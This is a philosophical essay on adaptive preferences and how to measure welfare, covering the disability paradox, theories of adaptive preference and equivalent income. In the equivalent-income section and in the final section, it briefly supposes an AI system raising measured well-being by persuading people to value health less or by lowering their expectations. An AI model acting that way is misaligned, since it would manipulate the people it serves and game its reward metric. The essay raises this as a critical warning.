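Many disabled people are content with their lives, though outsiders often disagree with them about how well they live. Researchers call this the disability paradox, after a 1999 study in which Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In another study, over 70% of stroke survivors called their health good or excellent, although most had some lasting disability.

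Doctors expect life with a spinal cord injury to be much worse than patients report. In a 2021 study cited in *Surrogate Wars*, 82.4% of physicians believed that people with spinal cord injuries have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. The article also cites a comparison in which only 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of patients with a spinal cord injury said they were glad. The 92% leaves out people who died or were too unhappy to talk to a researcher, but the gap is probably too large for that to be the only explanation.

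The doctors in the 2021 study were partly right, however. *The quality of life experienced by persons with spinal cord injury*, a Finnish study, lists several earlier studies in which these injuries lowered average life satisfaction. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* notes that some people who become disabled also report a lasting decline. In *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries*, Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka (2023) questioned 103 patients at a Ugandan hospital, on average less than two years after the injury, and 87.4% reported a poor quality of life. Nearly three-quarters had no job, and 84.5% had medical complications.

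Complications also seem to affect satisfaction after spinal cord injury. *Relationship between secondary health conditions and life satisfaction* covers 10,499 people with such injuries in 21 countries. Those who had more trouble with further health problems tended to be less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.418. People reported both their health problems and their satisfaction themselves, so gloomy temperaments could explain part of this. But if they had learned to be content with anything, their satisfaction shouldn't depend so much on their other ailments. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* reports that in Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews, people who rated their lives less favourably often mentioned pain and fatigue. Since disabled people evidently notice when things are bad, there is some reason to believe them when they say their lives are good.

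Outsiders expect disabled people to be less satisfied with their lives than they report being. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* concludes from earlier research that this can't be mainly because disabled people use the answer scale differently. Healthy people who imagine being paralysed concentrate on what would change, such as stairs and football, and forget that they would still have their friends and favourite books. They also underestimate how well people adapt. Adaptation is therefore part of the explanation, but this doesn't tell us whether the people who adapt are making a mistake.

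Patients who rate their lives highly may also be answering a different question from the one outsiders have in mind. *A Matter of Taste?* examines the daily lives of people who have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and use a feeding tube. When asked about their quality of life, they reported the good things they still experienced and took their disabilities as given, rather than weighing good against bad or comparing the present with the past. If this is common, patients who call their quality of life good aren't claiming to have lost nothing, so there is less of a paradox to explain.

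### Barnes's argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that we can't dismiss this testimony as adaptive without assuming what we would have to show. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, aims the argument at Nussbaum, who calls a preference adaptive when it is for something the person shouldn't prefer. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, sets out the reasoning that Barnes finds in Nussbaum's position. In steps, it is roughly this:

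1. A physical disability is the absence of a basic good, such as bodily health.
2. So a disabled life is worse than an otherwise similar life without the disability.
3. So a disabled person who prefers her own life prefers something worse, in response to her limited options.
4. So her preference is adaptive, and we can ignore it.

But disabled people and outsiders disagree about whether disability makes a life worse. If a deaf woman says she would rather be deaf, her statement is evidence on that question, and Nussbaum can't discard it on the ground that it is the wrong answer. Similarly, a gay man in a country that treats gay people badly may have a harder life than a straight man, but we don't conclude that he is fooling himself when he says he is glad to be gay.

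If disability isn't bad in itself, why would it be wrong to deafen someone? Barnes (2009) argues in a companion paper that her view doesn't permit people to cause disabilities or withhold treatment for them. By analogy, it would be wrong to move someone to a foreign country in her sleep, even if people there live just as well. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu were not convinced that Barnes could explain why causing disability is wrong. She answers in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that they misunderstand her position and underrate how peculiar our evidence about disability is.

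Her argument removes one reason for distrusting disabled people, but it doesn't show that they are always right, or that we should never doubt a contented person. Someone could use the same argument to say that when we call a malnourished wife's contentment adaptive, we merely assume that small meals are bad for her. But we have other evidence that they are, because malnutrition causes illness and early death. The women of Andhra Pradesh, who came to know both ways of life, also didn't want to go back. People with spinal cord injuries have often known both too, and their views are more mixed. Many are glad to be alive and satisfied with their lives, but may still want to walk.

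Barnes's own rule is to distrust a preference that comes from a wrong done to the person, as when a kidnap victim grows fond of her captor, but to trust one that comes from a fact about the person herself, such as her sex, her sexuality or a disability. Begon thinks this is the wrong distinction, because people can also lose important opportunities through their own bodies, for example through chronic pain, which hurts however well others treat them.

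Begon thinks deafness is different because it need not deprive anyone of a capability on Nussbaum's list, provided that schools and employers accommodate deaf people. The list includes the use of the senses, but not necessarily all five. Begon repeats Barnes's quotation from Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, whose world of touch "breathes and throbs with life". So Nussbaum has no good reason to dismiss a deaf woman who says she loves her life. Nussbaum would have more reason to doubt the same woman if she had never had a chance of a decent job and said that nobody needs one.

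### Three people and the tests

Three invented people show how the proposed tests differ.

Ruth lost the use of her legs in a car crash when she was thirty. Ten years later she edits books, sees her friends often and rates her life 8 out of 10. She says she wouldn't want her old life back.

Sunita eats after her husband and sons, and there is often little left. She is anaemic. She thinks a wife should eat last and would refuse a bigger share.

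Paul played professional football until he was 36 and expected to miss it terribly. He drifted into restoring old boats and now hardly thinks about football, though he never decided to stop caring about it.

Elster and Colburn both look at how a preference arose. Elster distrusts preferences that an unconscious process has fitted to the person's options, so he should distrust Paul's, and perhaps Ruth's, depending on whether she worked at accepting her injury. He has no such reason to distrust Sunita's, because her mother openly taught her that good wives eat last, and she never had a frustrated wish for more. But if Sunita is the one who is living badly, Elster distrusts the wrong preferences.

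Colburn asks whether a preference would survive if the person learned where it came from. This test works better for Paul and Ruth. Paul can say "I lost interest in football because I could no longer play" without wanting to play again. But Sunita's preference can also pass the test, because she can say "I eat last because my mother brought me up to" and go on eating last.

A bad origin doesn't make a preference worthless. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, even if her parents were wrong to force her.

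The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whom Breakey discusses, therefore holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she acquired it and even if she has never reflected on it. Amy, Ruth and Paul all pass this test. Breakey expects most people who have given up a hopeless desire to pass, because they want to be happy and are happier without the desire.

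Sunita's result depends on what she knows. She may think all women are tired, and a doctor who explained anaemia might change her mind about her meals. Breakey accepts that people who adapt because of a mistake can fail the test. He takes his example from Epictetus, who described fourteen-year-old girls who didn't know what else might make them happy, so when they saw that men valued them only for pleasure, they put all their hopes in adorning themselves.

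But Sunita may know all about anaemia and still believe that a good wife eats last, in which case she passes the test. We could make the test harder by asking whether she would endorse her preference after living in several other households and hearing every argument against it, but few of us could say with confidence that our own preferences would survive that. The underlying problem is that people reflect with the values they already have, so reflection may not reveal what is wrong with those values.

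Khader looks at what the preference is for. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing and that people formed in bad conditions. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes a further condition, that people might change the preference if they scrutinized it and experienced better conditions. She doesn't require the preference to have formed unconsciously or irrationally.

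Sunita's preference fits this definition. She needs more food than she gets, she grew up where women ate last, and she might well change her mind if she spent time among couples who eat together. Paul's new interests don't conflict with his flourishing, so it doesn't matter that he acquired them without noticing.

Ruth's case depends on whether basic flourishing includes walking. If we say it does, we face Barnes's objection. Khader keeps her account of flourishing deliberately vague and warns outsiders against "confusing difference with deprivation", which suggests that she would not count Ruth as deprived. It also helps to ask what would happen in better conditions, which for Ruth would mean ramps, since nobody can repair her spine. Suppose she stopped caring about films because she couldn't get into the cinema, and starts going again once it has a ramp. Then her indifference to films was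 adaptive, but her contentment with her life as a whole may not have been.

| Test | Ruth | Sunita | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she or he form the preference knowingly? | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Would it survive learning its origin? | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Would she or he endorse it on reflection? | Yes | Yes, if she knows the facts | Yes |
| Is it compatible with basic flourishing? | Yes, unless flourishing requires walking | No | Yes |

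Only the test of flourishing reliably identifies Sunita's preference as a problem, but Khader's version of it relies on predicting what might change people's minds. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) gives reason to doubt the common assumption behind such predictions, that obstacles explain every case in which women go along with their own subordination. If that is right, some women may not move towards flourishing when the obstacles disappear. Suppose it became clear that nothing would ever change Sunita's mind. Her preference would no longer fit Khader's definition, although she would be just as hungry. The definition would therefore miss the most stubborn of the harmful preferences it is meant to identify.

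### Bargaining with bad options

So far we have assumed that Sunita approves of eating last. An outsider who watches her do it every evening could easily misjudge whether she does. Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) describes two mistaken pictures of women in other cultures. In one, the woman is a "prisoner of patriarchy" who obeys only because others force her. In the other, she is a "dupe of patriarchy" who believes everything her culture tells her about women.

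Narayan's main example is the veiled women of the Pirzada community, who fit neither picture. They complained that the burqa made them faint in hot weather and trip into drains because they couldn't see. They joked that it made them look like water buffaloes, and they knew that seclusion had deprived them of schooling and freedom of movement. But many also considered the burqa part of who they were and would have felt uncomfortable without it. Others pointed out that it let a woman go out in a hurry in her old housework clothes. She could also tell her husband she was going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, and he wouldn't recognize her if he passed her in the street.

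In Narayan's view, such a woman chooses a bundle that includes some things she wants and some she doesn't, and she lacks the power to choose them separately. Sunita may be doing the same. If she asked for more food, she might start a quarrel with her mother-in-law that would be worse for her than going without the extra food. She would then prefer small meals and peace to large meals and a quarrel, without preferring small meals in themselves.

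Khader, who shares this concern, calls the outsider's mistake "psychologizing the structural", which means attributing to a woman's psychology what is really due to her options. She also warns against overlooking forced trade-offs between different parts of a good life. For example, a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may understand the risk well, but accept it because an angry husband might deprive her of her income and safety. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks she is just choosing the lesser of two immediate evils. On either account, better information about HIV would do little for her.

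Some women who follow such a custom may not be bargaining, though. Velji (2024) discusses a challenge from the anthropologist Saba Mahmood, who asked whether some women might aim to live up to the norms for their own sake. Such a woman doesn't wear the veil to get something else she wants. If Sunita is like this, the bargaining account misdescribes her as badly as the view that she has been duped.

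Narayan's political conclusion holds whichever description fits. She argues that the state should treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments makes it and nobody has literally coerced her, even if she faces strong social pressure. She therefore opposes laws against veiling, and asks readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear make-up and making them scrub their faces. She supports education, jobs and protection from force, all of which give women more options. Her standard is deliberately low because it is meant to determine only when the state may use coercion, not whether Sunita gets enough to eat.

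### Asking people what they would want

Critics could still call Khader's approach paternalistic, because it lets outsiders judge other people's preferences by a standard of flourishing. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo raises a related worry about Nussbaum's account. She distinguishes two kinds of respect that we owe people and argues that Nussbaum's account lets us show them only one.

Khader replies that outsiders should begin with a vague idea of flourishing and work out with the women themselves what a better life would be and what prevents it. Someone who did this with Sunita might learn that she would eat more if her sons always had enough. In that case the household would need more food, and a lecture about the equality of wives would not solve the problem.

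Adapted preferences could also distort what people say in these discussions, as they could in the public debates that Sen recommends. Khader answers that people who fail to want some things that are good for them usually still insist on others. Sunita might never ask for a larger meal but refuse to let anyone take her daughter out of school. An aid worker could start from Sunita's belief that girls matter and ask what it implies about food.

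But more options don't always help. Khader criticizes small-loan programmes that only give women an income, because a woman who earns more may face more violence at home. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* responds that such a woman needs both the income and protection from the violence. So we would have to ask both what Sunita would want if she had more money and what her husband would do.

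Khader admits that some people really don't prefer to flourish, and that they are the hard cases for her theory. She also denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, partly because that diagnosis would encourage objectionable ways of changing their minds. The review objects that a diagnosis can be true even if people would misuse it. Her method may be the respectful way to treat Sunita whether or not Sunita is autonomous.

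### Respecting a refusal and setting a ration

Bruckner's test is enough to judge Paul's case. He likes his boats, he would say so after thinking about it, and nobody owes him a football career. The test is also enough for most of what we want to know about Ruth, although we then have to take her word about a life most of us have never lived. For Sunita, we need to decide separately whether to respect her refusal of a larger meal and how much food a relief programme should provide for women like her.

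Breakey argues that an adapted preference can be a good reason for choices about one's own life but a bad reason for judgments about other people's lives. Suppose a woman lives where employers won't hire women, and she stops wanting a career. This may be sensible, and we should respect it. But she gave up the desire because of her own situation, so her reason doesn't justify denying careers to women in other situations. If she concludes that paid work is wrong for all women, including her daughters, she makes the same mistake as the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

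Begon reaches a similar result by distinguishing two senses of "adaptive preference". People may call a preference adaptive because it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, or because it is a poor guide to what justice entitles people to. She applies this distinction to the widows whose health Sen discussed. A mother who gave her food to her children may have judged her own interests correctly, because she cared more about her children than about herself or expected them to look after her later. Her contentment still wouldn't justify sending doctors to the widowers first.

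When deciding what people are entitled to, Begon would disregard a person's view that an opportunity is unimportant if they formed that view without ever having had the opportunity. Sunita could then refuse a second helping, but her belief that women need less food would not affect the ration. Applying this rule doesn't imply that she is irrational, but it requires a list of central capabilities and can exclude people through no fault of their own. Someone with severe chronic pain who considered freedom from pain inessential would have no say on that point, although Begon thinks hardly anyone in pain would hold that view. We also can't use the rule to determine whether Sunita would be better off with more food. For that we need a view about what is good for her, such as Khader's, and we risk making the mistake about her that Barnes accuses Nussbaum of making about disabled people.

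ASCOT, a questionnaire widely used to evaluate British social care, shows how an institution can respect people's adjustments without lowering what it aims to provide. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* (van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2017) explains that it covers eight parts of life, including food, safety, social contact and dignity. ASCOT's designers regard coping as good and think care services should help people adapt. But they based the weight of each part of life on a sample of 1,000 members of the general public, so if a lonely man stops caring about company, it still counts for as much in his score.

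The designers also compared the public's preferences with those of people who use care services, and found no substantive differences. This is evidence that people who depend on care haven't generally stopped valuing what they lack, but their answers about their own lives could still reflect adaptation. For example, the lonely man could truthfully choose the questionnaire's best answer, that things are "as I want", for his social life.

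## Can satisfaction measures be repaired, or should something replace them?

Someone who thinks welfare is satisfaction can't take the weights from the general public, as ASCOT does, because the score would then depend on what other people want. They have to improve the measure by counting only some of the person's own wants or judgements.

Sunita, the anaemic woman who thinks a wife should eat last, is a good test of such repairs. Suppose she has also always been content, rates her life 8 out of 10, and has never seen a household where women eat with the men. A successful repair would have to show that she is badly off without relying on anyone else's values.

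### Counting only informed preferences

Many philosophers count only the desires a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, discusses Peter Railton's version, which asks what an informed version of the person would want for the person as she is now, rather than for herself. An informed Sunita would know enough medicine not to need a doctor's advice, but she would want the actual Sunita to see a doctor.

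Philosophers disagree about how much the informed version should know. Richard Brandt limited her knowledge to the accepted science of her day and what public evidence supports, while most others set no limit. Even within Brandt's limit, the informed Sunita would know what anaemia is and how to treat it.

Accurate information can do much to correct adaptive preferences. Hawkins considers Celie, the main character of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her she is stupid. Celie presumably knows that some women leave such husbands, but she has never met an independent woman, and she underestimates her own abilities. If she knew what she could do, she might leave. But Hawkins suspects that Celie could learn all these facts and still not value her options properly.

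Hawkins also discusses a malnourished wife much like Sunita, and this suspicion is easier to defend in her case. Learning new facts could change her values if they depended on a factual mistake, such as a belief that women are less intelligent than men. She could also learn that two things she wants conflict, such as eating last and having more energy, but she may then choose to stay tired.

There may not even be a fact about what a fully informed Sunita would want. Hawkins notes that some critics, including Connie Rosati and David Sobel, think the idea of one person with full information is incoherent. One reason someone might think so is that some lives depend on ignorance. Never having known another life is part of what Sunita's life is like. If she spent a year in a city and came home, she would learn what it is like to return to her village, which is different from never having left.

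The order in which Sunita learned about other lives could matter too. Suppose she stayed for five years with a cousin whose family eats together, and then for five years with a strict aunt. She might come to find the cousin's household disorderly. If she had stayed with the aunt first, she might have found the cousin's household a relief. She would be well informed in both cases but have opposite preferences, and we would have no obvious reason to follow one preference rather than the other.

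A defender of the theory could say that a change is good for Sunita only if she would prefer it whatever order she learned things in. This would settle some questions, such as whether she should cure her anaemia with iron tablets, since any informed Sunita would presumably want to if she could go on eating last. But it would not settle whether she should eat with the men. So a person who has known only one way of life may have determinate informed preferences about her health but none about her place in the family, which is largely what Sen and Nussbaum's objection was about.

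### Sumner's authentic happiness

In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner (1996) tries to repair life satisfaction instead of desire. He connects welfare closely with happiness, which he understands as a person's satisfaction with the conditions of her life. This satisfaction counts as welfare only when it is "authentic", meaning that she is informed about those conditions and her judgement is autonomous.

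Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates the information requirement with a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife cheated on him, his children were nice because they wanted to borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling the company's money. A hedonist must say that his life went very well. Sumner asks whether the businessman would still be satisfied if he knew the truth. The businessman is well informed when no new information would change his assessment of his life.

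Sumner leaves it to the businessman to call his life a farce or say it was great anyway, and whether he had welfare during those years depends on what he decides. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions for authenticity lead him to extreme subjectivism. Petersen complains that if there are several informed assessments, it isn't clear which has authority. A woman who leaves a violent husband may at forty condemn her years with him and at seventy look back on them more kindly, without having learned anything new about them.

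Sunita may already know all the facts, so the reason to discount her satisfaction must come mainly from the autonomy requirement. Sumner introduced this requirement in response to people like Sen's contented poor. He thinks indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards, so they have never had the chance to form their own values. He denies that the values they hold are objectively mistaken.

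To apply this, we need a way to tell indoctrination from an ordinary upbringing, since everyone gets values from somewhere. Sumner thinks the most promising account is John Christman's, which is based on a value's history. On this account, a value is a person's own only if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to what was happening. If the process itself made reflection impossible, the test is whether she would have resisted under conditions that allowed her to reflect.

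Something like this can work. Hawkins describes the film *Water*, set in 1930s India, in which a Hindu widow hears that the rules keeping widows in poverty exist only to save their families the cost of feeding them. She is shocked, but by the end of the film she asks the man who told her this to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

It may not work for Sunita, though. Hawkins imagines a girl whose loving parents forbid her to talk to neighbours with different views about women and send her to a school that punishes independent thinking. Both Christman and Sumner would call this upbringing oppressive. But the girl trusts her parents and has not yet acquired the values that would give her a reason to object, so even if she reflected on what they were teaching her, she might see nothing to resist. Her belief that women should obey would then pass Christman's test, and so would Sunita's belief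 that a wife should eat last.

Sumner could drop Christman's test and disregard the satisfaction of anyone with an oppressive upbringing. Then Sunita's 8 would no longer count, but we wouldn't know what to put in its place. The autonomy requirement could also wrongly exclude misery. If an oppressive upbringing had taught Sunita to despise herself, and she was miserable as a result, her misery wouldn't count against her welfare. Petersen's example of a false belief suggests a similar problem with the information requirement. He imagines a man who points a toy gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. You were terrified only because you thought the gun was real, so the requirement seems to imply that you weren't badly off while he counted.

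Hawkins also thinks Sumner looks for the cause of low standards in the wrong place, or at least in too few places. Quoyle, in Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, adores a wife who despises him, steals from him and openly sees other men. He knows all this, and nobody taught him that husbands should put up with it. He grew up in an unloving family and thinks so little of himself that he expects nothing better. If he told an interviewer that his marriage was fairly good, neither better information nor freedom from indoctrination would be enough to correct his answer.

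### Is adaptation a red herring?

All these repairs depend on finding something wrong with how Sunita came to want what she wants. Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks philosophers have paid far too much attention to this. He takes no position on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but he argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

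We can see the appeal of this by comparing Sunita with an invented woman, Leela, who grew up rich and ate as much as she liked. At thirty, Leela read some old religious books, became convinced that wives should eat last, and is now as anaemic as Sunita. Her preference is not adaptive, since nobody had limited her meals, but if small meals are bad for Sunita, they are surely just as bad for Leela. Paul, the retired footballer, did adapt when he lost interest in a career he could no longer have, but this did him no harm. So we need to know whether what a person prefers is good for them, and the answer may be the same wherever the preference came from.

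This favours Khader over Elster and Colburn, because she asks whether a preference conflicts with the person's flourishing. It also suggests she could drop her requirement that the preference arose in bad conditions, at least if she only wants to know who is badly off. It helps a preference theorist less, because he would again need a standard of what is good for Sunita that doesn't depend on her preferences.

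*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, defends a narrower complaint about origins: some adaptive preferences involve a peculiar error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a man who always said he wanted a "challenging" job, meaning a difficult one, might fail to get it and then praise his dull job as challenging because it is hard to stay awake. This could explain why he seems irrational, but it doesn't show that the dull job is bad for him. It also doesn't apply to Sunita, who has meant the same thing by "a good wife" since childhood.

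A preference's origins can still matter as evidence, even if Dorsey is right that they don't explain what is bad about it. We learn more from people who know both ways of life, like the women of Andhra Pradesh, than from people who have known only one. Adaptation also distorts survey results, because it raises satisfaction scores where conditions are worst. This error wouldn't cancel out in a big survey, as random mistakes largely would.

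### Lists, items and weights

If we need a view about what is good for people anyway, we could measure that directly instead of satisfaction. A capability list such as Nussbaum's is one way. Governments and international organisations have also developed multidimensional poverty indices, which count the things a household lacks.

The best known is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. It gives a third of the weight to health, a third to education and a third to living standards, and it counts people as poor if their weighted deprivations add up to at least a third. Living standards consist of six items, so each has a weight of one eighteenth. Suppose the woman who draws foul water from the village well also lacks a proper toilet, electricity and clean cooking fuel, but lacks nothing else on the list. Her score is

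4 × 1/18 ≈ 0.22

so she isn't poor by this standard. If living standards had half of the total weight, each item would count for one twelfth. Her score would be

4 × 1/12 ≈ 0.33

and she would be poor. Her own contentment makes no difference to either result, but somebody's decision about the weights does. The index also gives everyone in a household the same score, so it can't show that Sunita eats worse than her husband.

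Sen thinks that each society should settle such questions through public deliberation. Lorgelly, Lawson and colleagues (2010), in *Outcome Measurement in Economic Evaluations of Public Health Interventions*, say a possible limitation of his approach is that he doesn't specify how to make the value judgements it needs. The United Nations Development Programme tried to follow his advice on a small scale in a 2011 survey in Chile. González, Dussaillant and Calvo (2021), in *Social and Individual Subjective Wellbeing and Capabilities in Chile*, report that it started from existing lists and showed them to small groups from different social classes, who made only minor changes. Like David Clark's interviews in South Africa, this is better evidence about what is on the lists than about what is missing from them.

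Some researchers prefer to use data to estimate how strongly each capability is associated with life satisfaction, and weight it accordingly. This avoids having experts choose the weights, but it brings back the problem of adaptation. If people without schooling don't miss it, they will be about as satisfied as everyone else, and schooling will get little or no weight.

The Chilean data show that this danger is real. Among the 2,535 people in the survey, González and colleagues found that satisfaction was consistently associated with having one's basic needs met, social ties, respect and a life project. They found no association with "understanding the world", their heading for education, and no systematic pattern for health. They also review an earlier survey of 778 people in England, Scotland and Wales, which measured 65 capabilities. Only 17 were correlated with life satisfaction, and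 after further adjustments only three mattered at every age: love and support, a life project, and feeling useful or included.

This doesn't mean a government may neglect schools and hospitals. The weak results for health may come from how the survey measured health or from people getting used to being ill, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone. González and colleagues say that such calculations may inform democratic debate but should never replace it.

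### Equivalent income

Economists have developed another measure, equivalent income, which is meant to respect people's own priorities without relying on how satisfied they say they are. In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq propose using people's ordinal preferences, meaning how they rank combinations of income, health and other parts of life. These rankings show what a person would give up for what.

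*Does going beyond income make a difference?* defines a person's equivalent income as the hypothetical income that, together with the best level of everything else, would give her the same utility as her actual situation. Suppose that a woman in poor health earns 1,000 a month and would give up 400 of it, but no more, to be fully healthy. She is then indifferent between two situations:

(1,000, poor health) ~ (600, full health)

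Her equivalent income is therefore 600. By this measure, a healthy person who earns 700 is better off than she is, although he has less money.

Suppose her life satisfaction rises from 5 to 7. This may be because she has become more cheerful in general, or because she no longer minds her illness.

| Her situation | Life satisfaction | What she would give up for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
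| At first | 5 | 400 | 600 |
| She becomes more cheerful | 7 | 400 | 600 |
| She stops minding her illness | 7 | 100 | 900 |

If she only becomes more cheerful, she would be happier both with 1,000 and poor health and with 600 and full health. She would still be indifferent between them, so her equivalent income stays at 600. It also stays at 600 if she only uses the satisfaction scale differently, because her preferences haven't changed. But if she minds her illness less and would give up only 100 to be rid of it, her equivalent income rises to 900. Changes in mood or in how people use the scale therefore don't affect equivalent income, but changes in the trade-offs people would accept do. An official or an AI system could raise it by persuading sick people that health isn't worth much.

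The same feature explains why its supporters prefer it to life satisfaction. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015), in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, point out that satisfaction levels can conflict with people's judgements about their own lives. For example, a healthy woman might earn 1,200 and rate her life 6, while a sick woman earns 900 and rates hers 8. Both would rather be healthy with 1,200 than sick with 900. The sick woman is better off by life satisfaction but worse off by equivalent income, which matches what both women think.

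Equivalent income also avoids a problem with asking what people would pay. Lorgelly and colleagues warn that people on low incomes give low figures, so a health programme for poor people can look less valuable than it is. Suppose one person earns 100 and would give up 40 for full health, while another earns 1,000 and would give up 400. Judged by what they would pay, the poorer person seems to gain only a tenth as much from a cure. But their equivalent incomes are 60 and 600, so she is much worse off, and a government can decide to help her first. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert see the ability to give some priority to the worse-off as an advantage of the approach.

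However, the result depends on which state of health we choose as the reference. Suppose two people both earn 1,000 and have the same illness. One would give up 400 for full health, and the other would give up 100. With full health as the reference, their equivalent incomes are 600 and 900. If we used their actual poor health as the reference, both would have an equivalent income of 1,000. Full health is a natural choice because nearly everyone wants it, but there is no equally obvious reference for family size or type of work.

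### Finding out what people would give up

Researchers can't usually observe anyone buying full health, so they estimate the trade-offs from surveys. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues review several ways to do this. Interviewers can ask people what they would pay, or ask them to compare or rate descriptions of different lives. Researchers can also infer the trade-offs from life satisfaction. Da Costa and colleagues find advantages and limitations in each method, and a lot of room for improvement.

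The last method is surprising, since satisfaction scores were what economists wanted to avoid. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose a survey finds that

life satisfaction = a + b ln(income) − c × (poor health)

where poor health is 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy ones. To find the equivalent income E of a sick person who earns 1,000, we look for the income at which she would be just as satisfied if she were healthy:

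a + b ln(E) = a + b ln(1,000) − c

E = 1,000 × exp(−c/b)

If b is 0.5 and c is 0.255, E is about 600. E does not depend on the constant a, so if everyone in the country were a point more cheerful, or answered a point higher for no reason, a would rise by one and E would stay the same. Adaptation that weakened the effects of income and illness in proportion would also leave E unchanged, because only the ratio of c to b matters.

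Uneven adaptation would distort E. If sick people got used to their illness and c fell to 0.053, E would rise to about 900. If people instead got used to extra income but not to illness, b would fall. With b at 0.25 and c at 0.255, E would be only about 360, as if people would give up nearly two-thirds of their income for their health. Evidence from panel studies and the TECHO houses suggests that people adapt to some changes much more than to others, so we can't assume these errors cancel out.

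Researchers have nevertheless used equivalent incomes with real data. Decancq and colleagues applied the approach to Russian households surveyed repeatedly from 1995 to 2003. Decancq and Schokkaert used European survey data for 2008 and 2010, and found that the growth of well-being in Europe looked very different once they included parts of life besides income and gave weight to inequality.

For Ruth, who lost the use of her legs and is glad of the life she has, equivalent income seems to give a reasonable result. If she would now give up little to walk again, her injury counts as a small loss, and she would agree. The result for Sunita is less reasonable. If an interviewer asks how much she would give up to eat as much as her husband, she will say she would give up nothing, because she doesn't want to eat that much. Her equivalent income then equals her actual income, and her small meals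 don't count as a loss.

Sunita might answer differently if the interviewer asked about health. She could refuse a bigger share of the food but gladly pay for tablets that made her less tired. Health is probably the better thing to ask about, but saying so requires a view on which parts of life to include, as it did for the capability lists. She also has to put a price on feeling well, and she may never have felt well as an adult. Cookson, whose work Lorgelly and colleagues discuss, rejected a similar proposal to combine capabilities with what people would pay, because he thought people's preferences were too adaptive and too easily created by the questioning itself.

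Studies that estimate average trade-offs for a whole population avoid this problem differently. They would assign Sunita the value that people in general place on health, so her resignation would hardly affect the result. This protects her much as ASCOT's weights protect the lonely man. But it gives up some respect for each person's own priorities, and that respect was the main reason to prefer equivalent income to a list.

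### Satisfaction beside measured conditions

Official statisticians mostly report several measures instead of choosing one. The OECD's framework treats subjective well-being as one of eleven dimensions of current well-being, along with others such as income, housing, health, safety and social connections. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people since 2011 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. It publishes the answers alongside measures of people's circumstances, such as healthy life expectancy and unemployment.

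Tamberg, Fisch-Romito and Steinberger (2026), in *Determinants of Well-Being*, give a good reason to keep both kinds of measure. If a population does well on every measured condition but still rates its life badly, the statisticians have probably overlooked something that matters to people. Conversely, if people rate their lives highly although many of them are ill or hungry, we have reason to suspect that they have adapted, that they use the scale differently, or that their lives contain good things nobody measured.

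The Chilean survey built in this comparison by measuring most capabilities twice. For housing, it asked people what they thought of their home's quality and whether they had drinking water, sewerage and hot water. For health, it asked for a general rating and whether a physical problem had limited their daily activities for more than ten days in a row in the past year. Only 9% called their health bad or very bad, while 23% reported such a problem. This gap isn't proof of adaptation, because many of the 23% may have recovered by the time of the interview. A researcher could look more closely at those who still had the problem and called their health good.

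In rich countries, the two kinds of measure may seldom conflict about serious poverty. González and colleagues cite research on German panel data that counted people as deprived if they had an inadequate income and also lacked certain important goods. These people's life satisfaction fell significantly, and they didn't adapt within the next four to six years. This agrees with the earlier finding that Germans don't get used to poverty, and it suggests that satisfaction scores there would usually reveal poverty too.

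A second column of figures can also help expose weaknesses in the satisfaction questions themselves. Tamberg and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with numbers tend to use only a few points on the scale. Asking people to place their lives on a ladder also produces answers more closely tied to ideas of power and wealth than asking about satisfaction does. If Sunita never went to school, her 8 might partly reflect how she uses the scale and how the question was worded.

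Publishing several figures side by side doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Health economists face this problem with cost-consequence analysis, which lists a programme's costs and effects in a table without adding them up. Lorgelly and colleagues observe that decision makers may find such a table clearer than a single number, but it can't rank programmes. If one programme would cure Sunita's anaemia and another would make her village more cheerful, an official with money for only one would still have to decide how much each result is worth.

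## How could an AI raise satisfaction by lowering expectations?

An official choosing between curing Sunita's anaemia and cheering up her village knows that these are different achievements, but an AI system rewarded only for satisfaction scores would have no reason to treat them differently. It would therefore favour whichever took fewer resources.

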